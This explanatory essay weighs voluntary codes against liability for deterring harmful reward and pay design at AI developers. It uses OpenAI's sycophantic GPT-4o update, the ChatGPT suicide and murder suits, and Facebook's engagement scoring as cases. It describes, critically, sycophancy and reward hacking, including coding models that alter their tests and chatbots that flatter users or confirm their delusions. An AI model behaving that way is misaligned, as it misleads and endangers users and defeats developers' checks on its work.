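# Voluntary codes beforehand or liability afterwards: deterring harmful incentive design at AI developers

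## Reward design and the choice between rules beforehand and liability afterwards

Incentive design at a company that develops artificial intelligence is the choice of what to reward. The company decides which answers earn a model a high score in training, and what earns its executives and staff bonuses and shares. Either decision can do harm. A chatbot that has learned to please may tell a sick person that he is well, and a manager whose bonus depends on growth has little reason to object. Legislators, shareholders and victims can discourage such choices through rules that apply before anything goes wrong, or through payments and penalties afterwards. Economists have compared the two approaches for decades, mostly for road accidents, pollution and dangerous products, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI developers.

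### What a model gets rewarded for

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on an enormous quantity of writing. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next fragment of a word well. The resulting model can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant, so developers add a further stage. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal. It can come from a paid rater who picks the better of two answers, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check, such as whether computer code runs correctly. Developers usually combine several signals and decide how much weight to give each.

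All of these signals stand in for something else that the developer cares about. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and people sometimes like answers that are false or bad for them. When users reward agreement and praise, training pushes the model towards sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. Either result can occur when a developer picks a signal that a bad answer can satisfy, even if nobody there intended it.

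### What the staff get paid for

The people who choose the reward signal respond to their own incentives. Suppose a company pays its product team according to how many users return each day, and the team notices that warm, admiring answers bring users back. Giving the thumbs-up more weight will then improve the figure that sets the team's bonus, while spending three weeks testing for flattery will look like a delay. The pay plan has then shaped the reward signal, even though no executive asked for a flattering model.

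The standard economic account of this effect is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employer and a worker who must divide his attention among several tasks. In the simplest version, there is one task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot, and the strain on the worker depends only on the total attention he gives. If the employer pays a rate for the measured task, the worker shifts hours to it from the unmeasured one, because each hour he shifts raises his income without adding to his strain. The employer gets more of the measured work and less, perhaps none, of the unmeasured work.

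From this, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and a worker who responds strongly to bonuses. Their model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the tested skills. They also mention a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. This was reward hacking by a person, and it closely resembles the coding model that alters its tests.

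The theory offers remedies besides a flat wage. An employer can forbid the competing activity, which can substitute for an incentive when performance is hard to assess. It can also split the jobs, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another person the rest with weak ones. At an AI developer, a separate group might check new models for flattery, receive no bonus for user growth, and have the authority to stop a release.

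This account of staff incentives fits the model itself only loosely. A model in training does not have limited hours to divide between tasks. It becomes sycophantic because training reinforces whatever the score rewards, and the score rewards approval but not accuracy. There is also no equivalent of a fixed wage, because this stage of training teaches the model nothing without a reward signal. Weaker incentives do have an equivalent, because developers commonly penalise a model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how strongly training can optimise for a flawed signal.

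Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the same body of theory to AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Whether or not he is right, damages cannot deter a model, so legal threats can affect training only through the people who choose the reward signal. Their pay and personal exposure to liability therefore matter a great deal.

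### Acting before harm and acting after it

Lawyers call a measure *ex ante* if it acts before harm occurs and *ex post* if it acts afterwards. A requirement that regulators approve a drug before anyone sells it is ex ante, and Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, uses it as his example of an approval-based system. A suit for damages is ex post, so it can influence an earlier decision only if the person deciding foresees it. Deterrence is a change in someone's choice because of the consequence they expect.

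Four mechanisms that operate after the fact (ex post) are relevant to harmful incentive design at AI developers. Clawback recovers pay that an executive has already received. Director liability exposes board members to suits on the company's behalf if they fail to set up and heed a system for monitoring its central risks. Damages suits make the company pay the people it has harmed. Reporting duties require the company to tell a public authority about serious failures. The alternative that operates beforehand (ex ante) is the voluntary code, a safety policy that a company adopts without being legally required to. Economists who write about ex ante control nearly always mean compulsory regulation. A voluntary code also operates beforehand but is not compulsory, so their findings apply only partly to it.

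### When the threat of payment is large enough

A threat deters a person when the sanction they expect exceeds the gain they expect. The expected sanction is the chance that harm occurs, times the chance that someone then makes the wrongdoer pay, times the amount paid.

Liability can easily fail to deter a harmful change, as an invented example shows. A company considers giving more weight to users' approval in training. The change would earn it $50m but carries a 20% chance of causing $400m in harm. The expected harm is $80m, so society as a whole should expect a net loss. But victims win full damages in only a quarter of cases because their claims are hard to prove. The company's expected payout is therefore 20% of 25% of $400m, or $20m. It makes the change because it expects a net gain of $30m.

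| Invented case: a gain of $50m | Expected payout | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, victims win one case in four | $20m | Goes ahead |
| Damages multiplied by 2.5 | $50m | Breaks even |
| Damages multiplied by 4 | $80m | Drops the change |
| Damages multiplied by 4, but the company has only $600m to lose | $30m | Goes ahead |
| Damages multiplied by 4, but the company puts the chance of harm at 5% | $20m | Goes ahead |
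| Ordinary damages, victims win three cases in four | $60m | Drops the change |

Any multiple above 2.5 deters this company. A multiple of 4 makes the expected payout equal the expected harm, so it deters any company that would gain less than that harm. At a multiple of 3, the expected payout is $60m, and a rival that stood to gain $70m from the same change would still make it, although the harm outweighs the gain. At 4 the rival would stop too, while a company that stood to gain $100m would rightly proceed. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, calls this the multiplier principle, under which the ideal penalty is the harm multiplied by one over the probability of punishment. Shavell (2005) gives the same formula in *Liability for Accidents*. If injurers who should pay for a harm *h* actually pay with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive.

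American courts can award punitive damages on top of the victim's loss, but they look at how reprehensible the conduct was rather than at the injurer's chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, that chance was significant. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, objects to the reprehensibility test and to the Supreme Court's ceiling of about ten times compensatory damages. The ceiling does not bind in the example, where the total is four times the harm. With compensation included, it allows a total of about eleven times the loss, so it binds only when fewer than about one victim in eleven recovers. When flattery misleads many people slightly, the share who recover could be much lower.

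The last row of the table is relevant to reporting duties. A duty to disclose failures doesn't increase damages, but it can help victims find out what happened and prove it. If it raises their success rate above 62.5%, ordinary damages are enough to deter the company. The row with the 5% estimate shows a weakness that larger awards cannot fully fix, because the company acts on its own estimate of the risk. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) compare this to a winner's curse, because under liability alone the developers who proceed most aggressively may be those who most underestimate the danger.

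The arithmetic also wrongly treats the company as a single decision-maker. The company pays the damages, but the manager who proposed the change may have collected a bonus and left before anyone sues. That manager's expected sanction is close to zero, whatever the damages multiple. Clawback and director liability address this gap, and they can work with far smaller sums because a sanction on an individual only has to exceed what that individual stood to gain.

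### Four considerations in choosing between liability and rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way for society to control a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

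A developer's engineers know which signals they use, how they weight them and what their internal tests found, and no regulator can easily match that knowledge. This favours liability, especially strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. As Shavell explains, a court applying strict liability needs to establish only the harm, while a regulator, or a court applying the more common negligence rule, must also work out what precautions were worth taking. Weil rests much of his case on this difference, arguing that experts disagree too deeply about AI risk for legislators to agree on rules, whereas liability lets developers act on what they know and makes them pay for any resulting harm.

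Most liability in practice is for negligence, though, and the advantage is smaller there. Weil expects courts to ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a system with certain high-level features. Courts could easily treat the weight given to a thumbs-up as one of those features and not examine it. Shavell shows more generally that if a court cannot observe some part of an injurer's care, that part drops out of the legal standard, and injurers neglect it under negligence but not under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting risks for fear of creating evidence against themselves. An internal study of how much flattery a given signal produces, for example, could help a plaintiff. A voluntary code has the advantage that the best-informed people write it, but they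 are also free to leave out whatever is inconvenient.

A large developer can compensate many individual users hurt by a sycophantic model, but it could not pay for a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability gives a company no financial reason to avoid harms whose damages would exceed its worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell lists several partial remedies, including compulsory insurance, direct regulation and a charge for expected harm. He illustrates the charge with a firm that has $100,000 in assets and whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1m in harm. The firm could not pay $1m in damages, but it could pay the expected harm of $10,000 in advance.

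For sycophancy, the most serious of the four difficulties is probably the chance that the company escapes suit. A user who enjoys a flattering answer may never learn that it was wrong. Shavell describes a similar position among people exposed to odourless, invisible carcinogens, and suggests that the state may be the better enforcer in such cases. Causation is also hard to prove, because courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a large group of users would have had a breakdown anyway and that a chatbot adds 300 more. The probability that the chatbot caused any one of the 1,300 breakdowns is about 23%, so on the statistics alone every claim fails and the company pays nothing. Under proportional liability, an alternative Shavell discusses, each of the 1,300 would recover 23%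 of the loss and the total would match the harm done. Chat records may make causation somewhat easier to prove, since they can connect a particular conversation to a particular injury in a way that polluted water cannot. Other harms hardly fit a damages suit, and van der Merwe and colleagues name election interference and damage to the information environment as examples.

Shavell shows that customers can discipline companies even without liability if they observe how risky each company's product is, because they will pay less for a riskier one. If they know only the average risk across the industry, a careful company cannot charge more for its care, so without liability no company takes care. Sycophancy may be worse than either case, since some users prefer the product that harms them. Weil notes that when the harm falls on people who are not customers, the victims cannot take their business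 elsewhere.

Liability costs less to administer than rules when harm is rare, because courts spend money only on the accidents that happen. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* notes that rules take a great deal of time and money to develop, enact and enforce. Developers adjust their reward signals often, and an agency that had to approve each adjustment would need a large technical staff. A general requirement to test for sycophancy before release would cost much less. When a single design choice does a little harm to millions of people, liability costs more than the alternatives because damages must be measured victim by victim. Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues put the lag between filing and final judgment at several years or even decades, and add that most viable claims settle before a court can clarify the law.

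The better choice therefore depends on the kind of harm. Liability has a fair chance of working where a reward choice seriously injures an identifiable person and there is a record of the conversation. Thinly spread deception calls for rules in advance because few victims will sue, and catastrophe calls for them because no company could pay for the damage. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) is an early model that combines rules with liability. A voluntary code alone carries no sanction, and the four considerations don't explain why a company would keep to it once doing so became expensive. Liability law may give the code some force, because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

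### What would count as evidence of deterrence

The theory so far predicts which mechanisms should deter harmful incentive design. To find out whether one does, an observer has to show that a developer changed a choice because it expected a consequence. A new reward signal or a revised bonus plan establishes the change, but the reason for it is harder to prove.

The most convincing evidence would come from a law that covers some developers and exempts others because of their size or location, with records of how both groups set rewards before and after it takes effect. If only the covered companies change course, the law is the likely cause. Such comparisons will be scarce for AI, where the leading developers are few and keep most details of their training secret, but industries with longer records offer better ones. The next best evidence is internal documents and sworn testimony, if they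 show that the people who decided weighed the sanction at the time. A company's public explanation is worth less, since the company has every reason to describe a forced change as a principled one. The absence of penalties proves nothing either way, because a fully effective threat never has to be carried out and a harmful change that a company abandons leaves no incident to count.

Changes that follow a scandal are easy to find but hard to interpret, because bad press, departing users, unhappy staff, letters from officials and the first lawsuits can all arrive within weeks of each other, and engineers may be fixing a fault that they would have fixed anyway. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025, months before families began to sue over harm to ChatGPT users, so no such suit could have caused the withdrawal, though the fear of one might have. Scandals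 also tend to follow unusually bad episodes, so some improvement afterwards is likely even if nobody responds to any threat. And if a company makes a correction only after the harm, no earlier threat prevented the original decision. It would be better evidence of deterrence if the same company or a competitor later turned down a profitable reward signal before it had hurt anyone.

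## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the suits over ChatGPT

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI developer rewards in training. The sycophantic update of April 2025 is an exception, because OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and had since changed its personality and helpfulness in a series of updates.

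### What OpenAI changed and why its tests missed the result

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and preferred the one OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

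The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights it had used, so we have only its word for the explanation.

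An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. A user asks whether his business plan is sound, and the model produces two answers. The honest one scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.95 for approval. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
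|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 28% | 0.716 | 0.626 |
| 36% | 0.692 | 0.662 |
| 44% | 0.668 | 0.698 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.725 |

The two answers score equally when approval has a weight of 40%. Suppose the weight starts at 20% and three teams each propose a change that adds eight percentage points. Each team tests its own change at 28% and finds that honest answers still score higher. The combined update raises the weight to 44%, and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI described something similar when it wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. Real training combines many more signals, and less neatly, but a small shift in their balance can still change which kind of answer training reinforces.

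OpenAI had three chances to notice the update's sycophancy before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on stored sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the rest kept the old one. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model found its behaviour slightly off, but they worried mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users in the trial liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

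The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the fault because they measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are similar to the signal that caused it. In the invented example, the flattering answer would score 0.95 and the honest one 0.5 in a trial that records only approval, so the worse model would win by a wide margin.

OpenAI also already had a voluntary code. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no test measured whether a new model complied with that guidance, and the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against codes that aren't backed by a test that can block a release than against codes in general.

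OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is still a measure of what users like, so it only partly corrects the fault. In the second account, OpenAI more usefully promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. If OpenAI had done both before April, a few testers' unease might have been enough to stop the update.

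### The families' suits

Lawsuits over chatbots had begun before the update. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered how the company had designed its chatbot.

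Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would address whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

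Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents blame the GPT-4o that OpenAI had offered since 2024. In its two accounts, OpenAI admits a mistake in the version it withdrew but describes the one it restored as more balanced, so the Raines have to show that the ordinary version was defective too.

Seven more suits followed in California on November 6, 2025. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin attribute his mental illness and suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The plaintiffs in all seven asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with Raine. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*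 (2026). The plaintiffs say users became dependent because of design features such as "heightened sycophancy," persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and constant prompting to continue the conversation.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the suits on February 3, 2026. Four more suits had joined by then, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers twelve. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order halted further challenges to the claims' validity until a coordination trial judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the law recognises them.

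First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, sided with the Raines. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams could not have protected herself by choosing another chatbot, because the conversations that led to her death were her son's. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that suit as a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that the cause of the mother's death and the cause of the son's were different questions. OpenAI may therefore have to defend itself over the same conversations in two suits.

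Plaintiffs kept filing new claims through 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, reported another that month, over a schedule for reducing anti-seizure medication. Victims and relatives have also sued over two mass shootings, one at Florida State University and one in Canada, and the state of Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still presented it as an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

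### What the plaintiffs must prove about training

The families use three main legal theories, which differ in how closely a court would have to examine the reward signal. California recognises two tests for a defective design.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Most useful evidence about training |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Staff knew that approval signals produce flattery and launched without testing for it |
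| Design defect, by consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the injury | Little, because the conversation matters more |
| Design defect, by risk and benefit | The design caused the injury; the company must then show that its benefits outweighed its risks | Results from the same model trained with other weights |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a risk that users would not recognise, gave no adequate warning, and so caused the injury | Internal findings on sycophancy and the dates when staff saw them |

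The duty of care in American negligence law is a general duty to avoid carelessly causing physical injury, though it usually excludes injuries that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI has admitted that its staff discussed sycophancy before April 2025, which makes that exclusion harder to claim. To prove a breach, a plaintiff would argue that a reasonable developer tests for a known fault and listens when expert testers are uneasy. Both of OpenAI's accounts support this argument, but only for people injured by the April version.

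Four of the suits invoke negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents also cite manslaughter. This approach fits reward design poorly, because an engineer who raises the weight on thumbs-up clicks has not deliberately encouraged anyone to die. The plaintiffs would need evidence of a very different state of mind.

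Strict products liability doesn't require carelessness, which makes it the more dangerous claim for a developer. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could apply that test after reading Adam's conversations, without asking how the model came to answer as it did.

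Under the risk-benefit test, the reward signal would matter much more. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, OpenAI would have to justify the design, and the jury would consider whether a safer one was practicable. For the April version, one plainly was, since OpenAI restored the previous model in about a day. For the ordinary GPT-4o, the families need another alternative. The Raines point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. That alternative is practicable, but it is a filter around the model, so a company that lost on this ground could add the filter without changing its reward signals.

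As a deterrent, liability for failure to warn has the same weakness, because a developer can meet the duty with a notice and keep rewarding its model for winning users' approval. Such a failure is easy to prove for the April update, however, because OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the change proactively and that its release notes contained too little information.

Under all three theories, the plaintiff must connect the company's choice to the injury. For a claim about rewards, this means showing first that the choice of reward changed what the model wrote, and second that what the model wrote contributed to the harm. If the developer has kept its old models, an expert could test the first step by running the recorded conversation many times through versions trained with and without the approval signal, then counting how often each one encourages the user. No experiment can settle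 the second step, because it concerns a person's state of mind.

A rule of evidence affects how much companies can safely disclose. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. But the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict products liability. A developer that promises new sycophancy tests after a failure may therefore be supplying evidence for a design-defect claim. OpenAI published its two accounts voluntarily, before the incident-reporting laws of California and the EU took effect, and its lawyers may be more reluctant to approve such accounts in future.

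### OpenAI's defences and the courts' answers

OpenAI's main answer in Raine is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its filing of November 25, 2025 said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The earlier history is a serious point but probably not a complete defence, because California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be more than one such factor. The referrals could help OpenAI by showing that a safeguard operated, but they could also help the plaintiffs by suggesting that its system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

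The company also blames Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It is hard to call it unforeseeable that a troubled teenager would confide in a chatbot used by hundreds of millions, and OpenAI itself wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It added that it had seen less of this a year earlier, which gives it a somewhat better argument about choices it made in 2024.

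OpenAI has a stronger defense in the shooting cases, because a third person committed the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a manufacturer that could not have foreseen the misuse of its product, and that some have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable. In the Florida suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Canadian suits, it denies having a psychotherapist's duty to report a patient's credible threats, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. These cases depend largely on whether the company should have alerted someone, so even a victory for the victims might not affect how it trains its models.

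OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service". Because products liability covers only products, this broader defence would, if accepted, defeat strict liability altogether. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI made the same argument in Florida in October 2026. The court in Garcia had rejected such an argument for Character.AI because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. That decision does not bind California's courts. In an earlier group of cases, a California judge ruled that social media platforms are not products but allowed a negligence claim against the companies to proceed.

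Character.AI had also raised a free speech defense. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the Garcia court let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which left the question open. A complaint about reward design has an advantage here because it targets a decision made in training, not an opinion the chatbot expressed. A California judge drew a similar line between design and content when upholding a verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). National Law Review also expects Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what others post, to offer little protection. The statute fits ChatGPT poorly because the chatbot composes its own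 replies.

The Florida cases may bring an early ruling on several of these points. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Judges can also intervene before anyone wins damages. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. The order, described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), was temporary and covered one account. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who sued in October, seek a much broader order as well as damages. It would limit children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party had verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family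 sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court agreed, a lawsuit brought after a death would have created an approval requirement that applies before further harm occurs.

### Whether the suits changed what the companies reward

If liability deterred harmful reward choices, we would expect companies to change their training after the legal threat changed. We can compare both companies' records with the pressures on them.

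| Date | Pressure | Change made or announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new safety features for minors |
| April 27–29, 2025 | Users complain about flattery | OpenAI restores the earlier GPT-4o |
| May 2, 2025 | Public criticism continues | OpenAI promises sycophancy tests before launches |
| June 2025 | The New York Times reports on users drawn into delusions | |
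| August 7, 2025 | | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it describes as less sycophantic |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | Senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | OpenAI reports retraining its model to handle distress and emotional reliance better; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
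| November 6, 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve suits | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI made its clearest corrections to sycophancy itself before any family had sued it. Users' complaints are enough to explain the rollback, and within days of it OpenAI promised new tests. It released GPT-5, after months of development, nearly three weeks before the Raines filed their suit. OpenAI did not mention a fear of litigation in either of its two accounts.

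Garcia's suit is a better test of whether the threat of liability deters developers beforehand, because it had been pending for six months by the time of the April update. OpenAI still launched the update without a test for sycophancy. The company may have thought the case had little to do with it, since a general assistant differs from a service built around invented companions and no court had yet ruled that a chatbot could be a product. If so, the threat failed because, as the theory suggests, a developer responds only to the risk it perceives.

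Changes after August 2025 are easier to attribute to the litigation, but other pressures arrived at almost the same time. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and two state attorneys general wrote to the company three days later. The retraining reported in October is the most relevant to reward design because it changed the model itself, not just the controls around it. It followed the suit, the official letters and months of press coverage, and the dates alone do not show how much each contributed. Bloomberg Law described the post OpenAI published on the day of the Raine suit as a list of safeguards the company hoped to improve. Some of that work had presumably begun before the suit.

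Character.AI's decision on minors is the strongest candidate for an effect of liability. While several families were suing it, the company stopped offering a large part of its service to a group of users who liked it. But the senators' bill had appeared only a day earlier, and the company was also answering the Federal Trade Commission. The decision was about who could use the chatbot, so it offers little evidence about what the company rewarded in training.

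OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o available. When GPT-5 replaced it, enough users objected to losing the warmer model that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI then kept it available for another six months, with the Raine suit pending for most of that time, which is some evidence against the claim that the suits deterred the company.

The sums involved may explain part of it. Edelson told Fortune that he expected to prove that rushing GPT-4o to market had raised OpenAI's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. He represents plaintiffs, and his figure may be far too high. Suppose the gain was only 1% of $200bn, or $2bn, and damages were $10m for each death, an invented figure. OpenAI would need to lose 200 cases before damages equalled the gain. Punitive damages, a court order restricting the product or a judgment against Altman personally could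 change that calculation. Most of the coordinated suits name him as a defendant.

The coordinated cases could also produce the internal documents that the public record lacks. The plaintiffs told the court they expected to examine terabytes of stored data and question many corporate witnesses. That evidence could show whether any manager weighed the threat of a lawsuit when choosing a reward signal.

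## Meta's ranking formula and the trials over addictive design

The coordinated suits against OpenAI may take years to reach a jury. Two juries have already decided comparable claims that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built apps that hold young people's attention in ways that harm their health. Leaked documents also list the points that Facebook's ranking system gave to each kind of user response. They describe an optimisation target, the quantity that an automated system is designed to increase, in more detail than OpenAI has published about its own. But the plaintiffs mostly challenged features such as endless scrolling, and no court has ruled on the points formula.

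### Points for likes, comments and anger

Facebook's ranking system decides which posts appear at the top of each user's feed. In 2018, after engagement declined, the company redesigned it to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published the system's scoring scale, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* reproduces.

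| User's response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or acceptance of an invitation | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people were connected, for instance as friends or as members of the same group.

In 2017, Facebook started counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). An angry reaction therefore counted as much as a loving one. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

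Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the result in 2018. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments were worth 480,000 points before any multiplier. The shares, even without added text, were worth another 65,000. A post that people only liked would have needed 545,000 likes to match it. Peretti said that BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to get attention.

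Facebook staff put together the first version of the weights in just over a month, according to an internal note of December 21, 2017, that CNN Business obtained. A spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research, tested several versions, and had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

Some employees foresaw the problem. One warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*) and thought the change might also let in spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

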